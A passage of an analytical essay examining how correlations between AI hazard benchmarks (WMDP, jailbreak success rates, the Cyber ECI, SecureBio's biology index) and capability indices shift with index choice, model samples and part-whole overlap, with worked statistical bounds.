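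A late August 2026 version of the ECI measures four abilities, which its developers named after the tests that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks such as freelance projects), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). WMDP's chemistry and biology questions are among the tests that define the scientific ability, along with GPQA and FrontierMath. This suggests that a science exam is a better index for these questions than a broad average that also includes puzzles and office work.

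The four-ability version predicted withheld scores much better than a single-ability one. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and at first, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. The test-takers included groups of people as well as models. The runs agreed only after the developers assumed that better-qualified groups are at least as good at everything as less-qualified ones, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic scale.

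Under the assumption about model families, the estimated ability of a new model with few scores depends partly on its release date. Hazard scores also rise over time, so the assumption alone could strengthen the correlation between hazard scores and estimated ability. The standard ECI does not use release dates, so it avoids this problem.

Answers to individual questions provide much more data than overall benchmark scores, so a statistical model fitted to them can estimate several abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, used more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, with results for 100 open-weight models. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and ten come from a collection of safety tests that includes WMDP. Ai2 fitted the model without labelling the benchmarks and found two main dimensions. One matched general reasoning, and the other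 matched safety, mostly in the sense of refusing harmful requests. Repeating the analysis gave the same two dimensions.

WMDP falls almost entirely under the reasoning dimension. Ai2 counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as success, so it reports a Pearson correlation of −0.89 with this dimension, which means the correlation for the hazard score is +0.89. That is higher than for GPQA (0.81) or MATH (0.70), which are both meant to measure reasoning, but lower than for MMLU-Pro (0.97).

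WMDP's correlation with the safety dimension has a magnitude of only 0.21, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests. Ai2 counts 0.21 as not significant because it uses a strict 1% threshold. With 100 models, the correlation would just pass the usual 5% threshold, but it would still explain only about 4% of the variation. A model's willingness to refuse harmful requests is therefore a poor predictor of its WMDP score.

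The correlation of 0.89 is consistent with the rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.875 that Ren and colleagues found with a principal-component score. It is weaker evidence that hazardous knowledge is just general reasoning, because WMDP was the only one of the 16 benchmarks devoted to dangerous technical knowledge, and the fit was therefore unlikely to find a separate dimension for it. Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could reveal different abilities. WMDP's own questions also helped to define the dimensions. The sample includes only models released by March 2025.

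## The same hazard scores against two indices

In July 2024, Ren and colleagues compared the same hazard scores with a principal-component score and with training compute. Their chat models are now old. All are open-weight and date from about May 2023 to April 2024, and none is a reasoning model. GPT-4o, which the team tested separately, scored well above the best of them.

The table gives the rank correlations, with signs flipped so that higher means more hazardous. The team had compute figures for only 21 of the 26 chat models, so the two columns cover slightly different samples.

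| Hazard score | Principal-component score | Training compute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 0.875 | 0.911 | +0.036 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 | +0.019 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 | −0.003 |
| Human jailbreaks | 0.314 | 0.152 | −0.162 |
| TAP jailbreaks | 0.428 | 0.225 | −0.203 |
| GCG jailbreaks | 0.284 | 0.092 | −0.192 |

A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The last three rows measure how often three kinds of jailbreak succeed on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Ren and colleagues score resistance to these attacks instead, so their figures are negative (−0.314 and −0.152 for human jailbreaks).

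WMDP scores have almost the same correlation with both indices. For jailbreaks, the correlation falls by roughly half or more when compute replaces the component score. Anyone who looked only at compute would conclude that capable models are hardly any easier to jailbreak than weak ones.

The pattern is similar for other tests in the study. For eleven tests with correlations stronger than 0.6, including the three parts of WMDP, switching the index to compute changed each correlation by less than 0.05. For eight tests with weaker correlations, including the three jailbreaks, the switch moved six of the correlations towards zero by between 0.16 and 0.26.

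### How far two indices can disagree

If two indices correlate strongly with each other, a hazard score can't have wildly different correlations with them. The exact limit follows from a short calculation. Call the hazard score's correlation with the first index r₁, its correlation with the second index r₂, and the correlation between the indices r₁₂. Rescale all three scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

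hazard score = r₁ × first index + u

second index = r₁₂ × first index + v

Here u and v are the parts that the first index doesn't predict. Their standard deviations are √(1 − r₁²) and √(1 − r₁₂²), and neither correlates with the first index.

The correlation r₂ is the average product of the two left-hand sides. Multiplying out the right-hand sides gives r₁r₁₂ from the first index, nothing from the mixed terms, and the average of u × v. That last average is the correlation between u and v times their standard deviations. Since a correlation can't go beyond −1 or 1, r₂ must lie within

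r₁r₁₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₁₂²))

The same limit applies to rank correlations, because a rank correlation is just a Pearson correlation between ranks.

Among base models, Ren and colleagues' component score and training compute have a rank correlation of 0.965. With r₁₂ = 0.965, the limits for two of the hazard scores are:

- For WMDP biosecurity, r₁ is 0.875, so the correlation with compute must be 0.844 ± 0.127, or between 0.72 and 0.97.
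- For human jailbreaks, r₁ is 0.314, so it must be 0.303 ± 0.249, or between 0.05 and 0.55.

The results for compute, 0.911 and 0.152, both fall within these ranges. But the hazard scores come from chat models, so the base-model figure is only a stand-in. The version that Ren and colleagues published later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives the chat-model figure as 0.96 in the text and 0.94 on a graph. The 0.94 is a rank correlation, while the 0.96 may be a Pearson correlation. Using 0.94 widens the ranges to 0.66 to 0.99 for biosecurity and −0.03 to 0.62 for human jailbreaks.

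Even when two indices correlate at 0.94 or 0.965, a weak hazard correlation on one can vanish or double on the other. From the formula, a positive hazard correlation is certain to stay positive on the second index only if r₁² + r₁₂² is greater than 1. This requires r₁ to be above 0.26 when r₁₂ is 0.965, and above 0.34 when r₁₂ is 0.94. Two of the three jailbreak results do not meet the 0.34 threshold.

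The limits are worst cases. If u and v are unrelated, r₂ equals r₁r₁₂, which would be 0.844 for biosecurity. The actual value is higher, at 0.911, so compute may contain some information about biological knowledge that the component score lacks. This would fit Hardy and colleagues' finding that larger models gain factual knowledge on top of general ability. The jailbreak results fall below r₁r₁₂, the midpoint between the limits, possibly because post-training affects both a chat model's benchmark scores and its readiness to refuse, while almost all of the compute figure comes from pretraining.

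The residuals can change a lot even when the correlation barely changes. Suppose all 26 models had compute figures and the indices correlated at 0.965. A typical model's WMDP biosecurity rank would then be about 3.6 places from the rank its component score predicts. Switching to compute would typically change that residual by about 1.8 places, or half its size.

### Are the differences larger than chance?

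The difference between WMDP's correlations with the two indices is probably not meaningful. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.74 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.875 across 26 models, and about 0.79 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.911 across 21 models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of forecasting in simulated worlds, found similar uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its models. Its combined score correlates with the ECI at 0.86 across about 24 models, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.93.

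Comparing separate intervals exaggerates the uncertainty in the gap, though, because the two columns mostly cover the same models. If the sample contains models whose WMDP scores follow their ability closely, both correlations rise together. Under a test that allows for this, chance would produce a gap of 0.036 or more about 20% to 30% of the time if the same 21 models had produced both correlations and the indices correlated at between 0.94 and 0.965. The gaps for chemistry and cybersecurity are smaller.

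The jailbreak gaps are harder to dismiss, because by the same test all three would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the test assumes identical samples, and the compute column is missing five of the 26 models. Removing five models at random would typically move a weak correlation by about 0.09. With that variation included, the gaps are only about 1.4 to 2 times as large as their standard errors. The missing five are also unlikely to be random, since developers choose whether to disclose their training data. If a few of them were capable models that were easy to jailbreak, leaving them out would weaken the correlation for reasons unrelated to compute as an index. Recalculating the component column on the same 21 models would settle whether the missing models explain the gaps.

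All three jailbreaks were also tried on the same models and the same set of requests, so their results are not independent, and it adds little evidence that they agree in direction.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows how correlations from small samples can mislead. One benchmark's correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. The audit also found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

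### Maths, knowledge and common sense

The NeurIPS version contains a more revealing comparison. Ren and colleagues split their capability benchmarks into three groups and calculated a separate component score for each. The maths index uses two benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. The knowledge index uses MMLU, MedQA and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The common-sense index uses seven others. These are the correlations:

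| Hazard score | Maths index | Common-sense index | Knowledge index |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 0.689 | 0.787 | 0.950 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.654 | 0.710 | 0.933 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 0.648 | 0.771 | 0.961 |
| Human jailbreaks | 0.224 | 0.296 | 0.378 |
| TAP jailbreaks | 0.315 | 0.415 | 0.379 |
| GCG jailbreaks | 0.188 | 0.238 | 0.339 |

The choice of index greatly changes the measured link between WMDP scores and general capability. The squared correlation for cybersecurity is 0.42 with the maths index and 0.92 with the knowledge index. Two researchers could use the same hazard scores and respectable sets of benchmarks, yet one could report that general capability explains less than half of the variation in models' WMDP ranks and the other that it explains nearly all of it.

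The paper doesn't specify which models this table covers, but the jailbreak correlations are close to those for chat models and far from those for base models. If the table covers the 22 chat models in the NeurIPS version, the gap between 0.648 and 0.961 is more than four standard errors, too large to plausibly be chance. The jailbreak differences are much smaller and could easily be noise.

If cybersecurity correlates at 0.961 with one index and 0.648 with another, those two indices can't correlate with each other at more than 0.83. The maths and knowledge indices therefore measure noticeably different things, or at least one of them measures its subject poorly. Both may be true. An index made from two benchmarks averages out little of their individual quirks, and MATH had the weakest link to the overall component among chat models.

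The very high correlations with the knowledge index also warrant some caution, because WMDP uses the same multiple-choice format as the benchmarks in that index. One would expect a correlation of 0.96 if WMDP mostly measures how many technical facts a model knows and how well it handles four-option questions. The correlation is much weaker evidence about whether practical hacking skill follows general ability.

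I would put more weight on this table than on the comparison with compute.

 Every correlation in it presumably comes from one set of models, whereas the compute column lacks five of them.

### Revising an index

The NeurIPS version also changed the main component score. It added two benchmarks, GPQA and a test of predicting Wikipedia text, and dropped four chat models, the weakest and three of the six strongest. The WMDP correlations went from 0.875 to 0.87 for biosecurity, from 0.811 to 0.86 for chemistry and from 0.860 to 0.87 for cybersecurity. This revision changed the chemistry correlation more than replacing the component score with compute did.

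Weak correlations again changed more than strong ones. When models received direct requests for help with illegal activities, without a jailbreak, the correlation between capability and harmful compliance was 0.10 with one index and −0.09 with the other. Both numbers are close enough to zero that the change of sign means very little.

The correlations for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tests whether models behave unethically, changed much more, but probably not because of the index. With higher scores meaning safer behaviour, the correlation for ethical violations was −0.53 in the July version, meaning more capable models behave worse, and +0.55 in the NeurIPS version, meaning they behave better. The other two MACHIAVELLI measures also changed sign while staying almost the same size, so the most likely explanation is that the scores are reversed in one version. Anyone comparing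 hazard correlations across papers should first check the direction of the scores.

Ren and colleagues also tested the index by removing one benchmark at a time. Among chat models, only removing BIG-Bench Hard changed capability scores more than slightly. This is mildly reassuring, but the analysis didn't measure how each removal changed the correlations between capability and hazard scores.

### Newer indices

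Comparisons of one hazard score with several recent indices are hard to find. The closest is *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a study of which tasks 20 models prefer to do. Its main index is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, chosen because many of the models had saturated MMLU. The researchers then recalculated 15 correlations with six other indices, and 14 kept their sign. Those six indices correlated with the main one at 0.75 to 0.97.

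Keeping the same sign is a fairly weak test, since a correlation can fall from 0.6 to 0.1 and still pass. But with r₁₂ = 0.75, only correlations above 0.66 are certain to stay positive, so the results were more stable than they had to be. These results are about preferences, however, and hazard scores, which measure dangerous skills, may behave differently.

Other studies report how closely the ECI agrees with other capability measures, and their figures are enough to calculate the limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, found a rank correlation of 0.918 between the ECI and LMArena's chatbot ratings across 53 models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the ECI and its own index across 118 model versions. The table shows the limits that each level of agreement would set for a strong and a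 weak hazard correlation.

| Pair of indices | Correlation between them | If the first hazard correlation is 0.875 | If it is 0.314 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI and the index in *Economic Depreciation* | 0.97 | 0.73 to 0.97 | 0.07 to 0.54 |
| Component score and compute, chat models | 0.94 | 0.66 to 0.99 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| ECI and LMArena ratings | 0.918 | 0.61 to 1.00 | −0.09 to 0.66 |
| Least similar pair in Wang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.34 to 0.98 | −0.39 to 0.86 |

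These ranges apply only if the indices agree as well among the models in the hazard study as they do among the models used to measure their agreement. Indices that agree across several years of models usually agree less within a group of similar models, so the true ranges for leading models are probably wider.

*PropensityBench* found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and capability, using only LMArena ratings to measure capability. *Frontier Lag* puts the Pearson correlation between those ratings and the ECI at 0.934. If the same figure held for the 12 models in *PropensityBench*, their safety scores would correlate with the ECI at somewhere between −0.26 and 0.45. Switching to the ECI could therefore change the sign of the correlation, but could not make it nearly as strong as the correlations for WMDP.

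## When the index contains the hazard test

A capability index can include the hazard test it is being compared with. The test's scores then count on both sides of the comparison, so part of the correlation is the test's correlation with itself. This is called *part-whole overlap*.

Two of the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists in the ECI are hacking tests, Cybench and ExploitBench. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far a model gets towards running its own code by exploiting each one. The ECI also includes METR's time horizons, which can stand in for a hazard score when the concern is autonomy.

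Ho and colleagues included Cybench in their original fit but not time horizons. Their test of how well the index predicts time horizons, which gave an R-squared of 0.85, was therefore fair. Repeating the test with today's ECI would partly use time horizons to predict themselves, because the index now includes them.

The overlap in *Safetywashing* is less direct. Ren and colleagues compared WMDP with an index of 12 other benchmarks, including MedQA, a medical exam whose subject is close to that of WMDP's biosecurity questions.

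### The same test or the same subject

A model's score on a test depends on its general ability, its skill in the test's field, how well it handles the test's format and particular questions, and luck. The hazard score and the capability index share more or fewer of these factors depending on the kind of overlap between them.

If the index includes the same test result that the researcher plots as the hazard score, that result affects both axes, including any chance error in it. If the researcher runs the test again for the hazard score, the chance error will differ, but the questions and format will be the same. Beyond general ability, two different tests in one field, such as MedQA and WMDP biosecurity, mainly have skill in that field in common. Their shared multiple-choice format may also link their scores.

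Chance errors shared by the index and the hazard score always inflate their correlation. Whether skill in a shared field also inflates it depends on the question being asked. MedQA belongs in the index if medical knowledge counts as part of general ability, but not if the question is whether hazardous biology knowledge follows from ability in *other* subjects.

### How much a test adds to its own correlation

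A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose there are k tests, each standardised to have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of c. The index is the sum of their scores, and the first test is the hazard test.

The covariance between the hazard test and the total is 1 (from the hazard test itself) plus c for each of the other k − 1 tests. The variance of the total is k (from the tests' own variances) plus c for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the total gives

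correlation with the total = (1 + (k − 1)c) / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

If the researcher leaves the hazard test out of the index, the 1 disappears from the covariance and only k − 1 tests contribute to the variance:

correlation with the rest = (k − 1)c / √((k − 1) + (k − 1)(k − 2)c)

The clearest case is four uncorrelated tests, where c is 0. The hazard test's correlation with the rest is 0, as it should be, but its correlation with the total is 1/√4, or 0.50.

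Scores on real benchmarks correlate strongly, so the next table uses c = 0.73, the median correlation that Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks.

| Tests in the total | Correlation with the total | Correlation with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 59 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

With 59 tests the overlap hardly matters. With four it adds almost 0.09, and with two it adds 0.20.

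How much one test can affect a model's index score depends on how many tests that model has taken, which is usually far fewer than the index contains. The ECI requires only four scores per model. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, or about seven each. There has been the least time to test new models, which are often the ones hazard researchers care about most. A single test can matter even more in Epoch's field-specific indices, because they accept models with just two scores in the field.

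As the number of tests grows, both columns approach √0.73, or about 0.85. If a single shared ability is the only reason the tests correlate, this limit is the hazard test's correlation with that ability. With four tests, keeping the hazard test in the index therefore overstates the correlation by about 0.04, and removing it understates the correlation by about 0.05, because an average of three tests is a noisy measure of ability.

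### Unequal weights

The ECI is not a plain total, so a hazard test can count for more or less than its equal share. In the current fit, a test's weight in a model's score is roughly the squared steepness of the test's curve at that point, divided by the variance of the noise. With Epoch's formulas for the curve and the noise, this is proportional to

α²μ(1 − μ) / σ²

where α is the test's slope, μ is the model's expected score and σ is the test's noise level. A test on which the model scores 98% has only 8% of the weight it would have at 50%. Cybench should therefore have little influence on the ECI of a model that has nearly saturated it, while ExploitBench, which is harder, could have much more.

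A test's weight also depends on its slope. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so ARC-AGI gets about seven times the weight if the two have the same noise and the model gets the same score on both. If a hazard test were as steep as ARC-AGI and the model's only other results were on three tests as shallow as WeirdML, the hazard test would get about 70% of the total weight.

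Including the hazard test in the index can hide a gap between a model's hazard skill and its general capability. Suppose a developer suppresses a model's hacking skill, so that its score on the hazard test implies an ability of 140, while its other scores all imply 150. The true gap is 10 points. If the hazard test has a quarter of the weight, the model's index is 147.5 and the gap appears to be 7.5 points. If the hazard test has 70% of the weight, the index falls to 143 and the gap shrinks to 3 points, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

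How an index divides up its tests can also change their weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. In the example with four equal tests, counting the hazard test twice would raise its correlation with the total from 0.89 to 0.93.

### Medical questions and WMDP

A related test inflates a correlation much less than an identical one. Ren and colleagues' 12 capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.675 on average. If WMDP biosecurity also correlated at 0.675 with each of them, its correlation with their total would be

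12 × 0.675 / √(12 + 132 × 0.675) ≈ 0.81

If its correlation with MedQA, one of the twelve exams, were 0.85 instead because both involve biology, the result would rise by less than 0.02, to 0.82.

The published correlations suggest that the real effect is no larger. Biosecurity correlates with the full index at 0.875, and cybersecurity, which has nothing to do with medicine, at 0.860. MedQA should have much more influence on the knowledge index from the NeurIPS version of the paper, where it is one of only three benchmarks. Yet cybersecurity correlates with that index at 0.961 and biosecurity at 0.950, so medical content can't be the main reason for these high correlations.

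### Why benchmarks correlate so well with the ECI

Epoch AI also compared each benchmark with the ECI. The median rank correlation was 0.90, versus 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Epoch AI describes the higher correlation as expected, since the ECI uses each of these benchmarks as an input. This overlap may not explain the whole difference of 0.17.

Most of the increase in correlation from 0.73 to 0.88 probably doesn't come from including the benchmark in its own index. For models with seven scores each, the formulas give a correlation of 0.83 between a benchmark and the average of the other six. This is higher than 0.73 because an average of six tests is less noisy than one test. Including the benchmark in the index then raises the correlation by about 0.05, to 0.88.

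The last 0.02 may come from the choice of models. Two benchmarks can be compared only on models that took both, sometimes as few as five. A comparison with the ECI can use nearly every model that took the one benchmark, and a wider range of models usually produces a stronger correlation. This breakdown is rough, because the formulas assume equal weights and Epoch's figures are medians of rank correlations. (Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, but this makes little difference here.)

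Measures outside the ECI correlate with it as strongly as its own components do. Epoch AI excludes ratings like LMArena's because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. In *Frontier Lag*, LMArena's ratings have a rank correlation of 0.918 with the ECI, slightly above the median for the ECI's components. Time horizons had an R-squared of 0.85 with the ECI before they were added to it, which implies a correlation of at least 0.92. A correlation of 0.9 between a hazard score and the ECI is therefore not enough to show that overlap produced it.

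Nor does being in the index guarantee a high correlation. Among the benchmarks that Epoch compared with the ECI, the lowest correlation was 0.46.

### Refitting without the hazard test

The obvious remedy is to recalculate the index without the hazard test. For a principal-component score, this means repeating the analysis on the remaining benchmarks, because the weights may change. For an index like the ECI, it means re-estimating the abilities, difficulties and slopes. Ho and colleagues have published their code and report that their version takes at most several seconds to fit.

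Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses an online tool that lets users design their own variant of the ECI. As a shortcut, a researcher could use it to select every benchmark except Cybench and ExploitBench. The difficulties and slopes would still come from the full fit, which includes those two hacking tests, but with 59 benchmarks the remaining overlap should be very small.

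Some models may drop out after the refit because they no longer have four usable scores. The researcher should compute both the old and new correlations on the models that remain. Otherwise a change in the sample could look like the effect of removing the test.

Removing a test also makes the index noisier. In the example with four equal tests, the reliability of the index falls from 0.92 to 0.89, which is why the hazard test's correlation with the remaining tests is only 0.81. The attenuation formula corrects for this by dividing 0.81 by √0.89, which gives 0.85 as the hazard test's correlation with the shared ability. This correction assumes that the tests have only one ability in common.

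A harder problem is that hazard tests also measure ordinary skills. To solve a Cybench task, a model has to write code, read the output, notice mistakes and keep going for many steps, as it would in plenty of harmless work. If a researcher removes Cybench from the index, then the other hacking tests, and then coding tests because they resemble hacking, each step reduces the overlap with the hazard test but also leaves the index measuring less of general ability.

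Suppose that tests in the same field correlate at 0.80 and tests in different fields at 0.64, as in the earlier model of field skills. The hazard test measures hacking, which depends on coding skill. The index contains two coding tests and one test from each of four other fields.

- With all six tests in the index, the hazard test correlates with it at 0.82.
- Without the two coding tests, the correlation is 0.75.
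- If two tests from new fields replace the coding tests, it is 0.76.

Most of the fall comes from losing coding. The number of tests accounts for little of it, since adding two replacements recovers only about 0.01. In this model, the hazard test's correlation with general ability is exactly 0.80. The index with coding slightly overestimates this correlation, and the index without coding underestimates it by more.

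The same difficulty is worse for time horizons. It is reasonable to take METR's result out of the ECI, but taking out every test that involves long computer tasks would leave an index of exam questions, puzzles and short problems. A low correlation between that index and autonomy would mean little more than that exams are different from long tasks.

Removing the hazard test from the capability index is almost always justified. Removing related tests as well changes the question from whether hazard scores rise with general capability to whether they rise with capability in other areas, so researchers should state which question they are testing.

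### General ability inside the Cyber ECI

Refitting the capability index without the hazard test removes the overlap from the horizontal axis. The Cyber ECI also creates a connection on the vertical axis, because general benchmarks help determine the hazard score.

The general ECI contains too few hacking tests to support a separate cybersecurity index, so Epoch AI adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and fits all the benchmarks together by least squares. This joint fit estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, and a single ability for each model that explains both its general and hacking scores. As with its other field-specific indices, Epoch then keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from its cybersecurity scores alone to get its Cyber ECI.

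Epoch AI described about fifteen cybersecurity tests when it introduced the index in June 2026. The count of 34 may partly reflect how Epoch divides them. It counts a collection of capture-the-flag challenges from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty. By Ho and colleagues' argument, dividing a collection this way gives it more weight.

The joint fit ties the pace of the Cyber ECI to that of the general index. The next table shows two invented hacking tests, one where scores rise quickly with general ability and one where they rise slowly.

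| General ability | Score on the fast test | Score on the slow test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 38% |
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 88% | 62% |

If general benchmarks largely determine the three models' abilities, the joint fit gives both tests a difficulty of 140, with a slope of 0.20 for the fast test and 0.05 for the slow test. The ECI's equation then converts the scores back into abilities. A score of 88% on the fast test corresponds to 140 + 2/0.20 = 150, and a score of 62% on the slow test corresponds to 140 + 0.5/0.05 = 150. The difference in pace changes only the slopes, so either test gives the models Cyber ECIs of 130, 140 and 150.

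This is why Epoch warns against using its field-specific indices to compare long-run progress across fields. If hacking skill had improved twice as fast as general ability since 2023, the Cyber ECI would still rise at about the same overall pace as the general ECI.

The level of the index has a similar problem when different generations of models take different tests. Suppose that models with a general ability of 130 score 50% on an old hacking test, and models with a general ability of 160 score 50% on a new one. If no model took both, the joint fit sets the tests' difficulties at 130 and 160 and gives the two generations Cyber ECIs of 130 and 160. But the new test might be no harder than the old one, in which case hacking skill hasn't improved. The fit can't tell from the cybersecurity scores whether the new test is harder, so it relies on the general scores. Models that took both tests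 would provide some independent evidence, though the difficulties would still depend partly on general scores.

A correlation between the Cyber ECI and the general ECI over several years therefore partly results from how the indices are constructed. Removing Cybench and ExploitBench from the general index would not fix this, because the two indices are connected through the difficulties and slopes of all the cybersecurity tests. Raw scores on one hacking test, or an index fitted only to hacking tests, would be better for studying the long-run link. Such an index would need enough models that have taken both old and new tests, and these may be hard to find.

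The Cyber ECI is better suited to finding a single model that is unusual for its generation. Suppose a fourth model also has a general ability of 150 but scores 98% on the fast test. Its score corresponds to 140 + 3.9/0.20, or about 159, so it is nine points better at hacking than its general ability predicts. The index shows this gap as long as many other models determine the test's difficulty and slope. If only a handful of models had taken the test, the new score would change the curve and shrink the gap.

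Lasting differences between developers can also appear. Epoch AI reports that Claude models from most generations have a higher SWE ECI than general ECI, and that their Math ECI is usually lower than their general ECI. The maths gap may be closing, since it is less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

These gaps look smaller than they are because the general ECI includes the coding and maths benchmarks. If coding tests make up 30% of the weight in a model's general score, a gap of 3 points between its SWE ECI and general ECI means a gap of about 4.3 points between coding and everything else. The overlap affects the Cyber ECI less, since only two of the general ECI's benchmarks are hacking tests.

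### Mythos Preview's lead

Claude Mythos Preview made the best-known jump on the Cyber ECI. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the index from early 2025 onwards and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. *Frontier Lag* gives the general ECI's pace from March 2023 to April 2026 as 12.5 points a year. At that pace, seven months would be about 7 points.

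The trend line depends on the date, not on general ability, so a model that is ahead in everything will also be ahead of trend in hacking. A seven-month lead over the trend is therefore not the same as a seven-month residual after accounting for general ability. Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points on Anthropic's internal index amounts to about five months of general progress, which suggests that it was ahead in general ability too.

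Subtracting five months from seven suggests that only about two months of the lead were specific to hacking, but this estimate is very rough. The two leads come from different tests and different trend lines, and Anthropic's index may include hacking tests. The interval for the hacking lead alone is 3 to 13 months, so the part specific to hacking could be anywhere from nothing to most of a year. The seven-month figure is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a big step forward in hacking, but we can't infer much from it about whether general or targeted training was responsible.

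The lead also covers only part of hacking. Most of the tests in the Cyber ECI measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, often one the test describes. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code and considers the evidence for a jump in that skill much less clear. Much of the improvement came from ExploitBench, a similar test called ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks, and a set of flawed financial contracts from the Ethereum blockchain.

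Using ExploitGym as an input requires a judgement about what counts as a perfect score. It has 898 real flaws, but some may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires. Its developers estimated that 60% to 70% are possible, so Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score. Any maximum of 50% or more gives similar results.

Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. A researcher who paired the early version's hacking scores with the later version's general scores would get a residual that is too low, and might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had held back the model's hacking skill. Epoch reports the two versions separately on the Cyber ECI, and the early one has no general ECI.

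### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio announced its Bio Capabilities Index, which follows the ECI's method, as part of a public dashboard. The dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years, using more than a dozen measures. SecureBio runs the tests with the same procedure and settings, which should make its scores less noisy than the ECI's, which come from a mix of developers' reports and outside leaderboards.

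The announcement doesn't list the tests in the index or explain how SecureBio sets the scale. It also doesn't specify whether SecureBio fits the biology tests alone or together with general benchmarks, as Epoch does for the Cyber ECI. If SecureBio fits them alone, the index is independent of the ECI apart from similar subject matter. None of SecureBio's own tests is among the ECI's 59 benchmarks, although two of those benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, contain biology questions. If SecureBio uses a joint fit, general ability influences the estimated difficulty of the biology tests, and the method itself produces part of any long-run correlation with the ECI.

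Overlap is a bigger concern for anyone who compares the index with one of SecureBio's tests. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 used the Virology Capabilities Test, two tests modelled on it, 96 questions on very rare expert knowledge, and two groups of tasks in which models use biological software. If the index includes all of these, the virology test would correlate with it partly because the index contains the test's own scores and partly because two other components share its design. SecureBio also reports the virology test both in full and without the questions that need images, and including both versions would count many questions twice.

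Refusals could be another shared component. Claude Opus 4 refused almost all of the test on dangerous pathogens and more than half of the molecular biology test. If SecureBio counts refusals as wrong answers, they lower several of the index's inputs at once, and the index partly measures a model's willingness to answer. The announcement doesn't specify whether the index uses scores that count refusals as zeros or leave them out.

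Even a completely separate biology index would probably correlate more strongly with the ECI than a single biology test. Suppose again that tests correlate at 0.80 within a field and 0.64 between fields. One biology test would correlate at 0.78 with a general index of ten tests, each from a different field outside biology. An index of six biology tests would correlate with it at 0.85. The increase comes entirely from averaging out the noise and quirks of single tests, so comparing the two correlations would not show whether biology had become more closely related to general ability.

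The mix of tests in such an index is also likely to change. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's aim to move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to study biology benchmarks relevant to misuse. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk.

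An index can therefore contain twelve biology tests and still depend on only two or three of them to rank the newest models. For those models, the formula table's rows for two and four tests estimate the overlap better than the row for twelve.

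## Which models each index covers

No index covers every model, so changing the index usually changes the sample too. Ren and colleagues, for example, had component scores for 26 chat models but compute figures for only 21 of them. A different sample can change the correlation with a hazard score even if both indices measure ability equally well.

### One list of models, several samples

Epoch AI's analysis of the pace of AI progress lists METR's time horizons for 33 models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The time horizon can again serve as a proxy for a hazard score. The table shows how many of the 33 models each index covers, based on the compute figures and ECI scores in the same analysis.

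| Index | Models left | Open-weight models left | Models left with a time horizon over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full list) | 33 | 9 | 10 |
| Training compute | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| ECI | 26 | 7 | 9 |
| Both compute and ECI | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Ren and colleagues' component score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch's compute figures cover all nine open-weight models but only 6 of the 24 closed models. Of the ten models with time horizons over an hour, only GPT-5 and Grok 4 have compute figures. The count of closed models excludes five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, whose compute Epoch estimated from benchmark scores.

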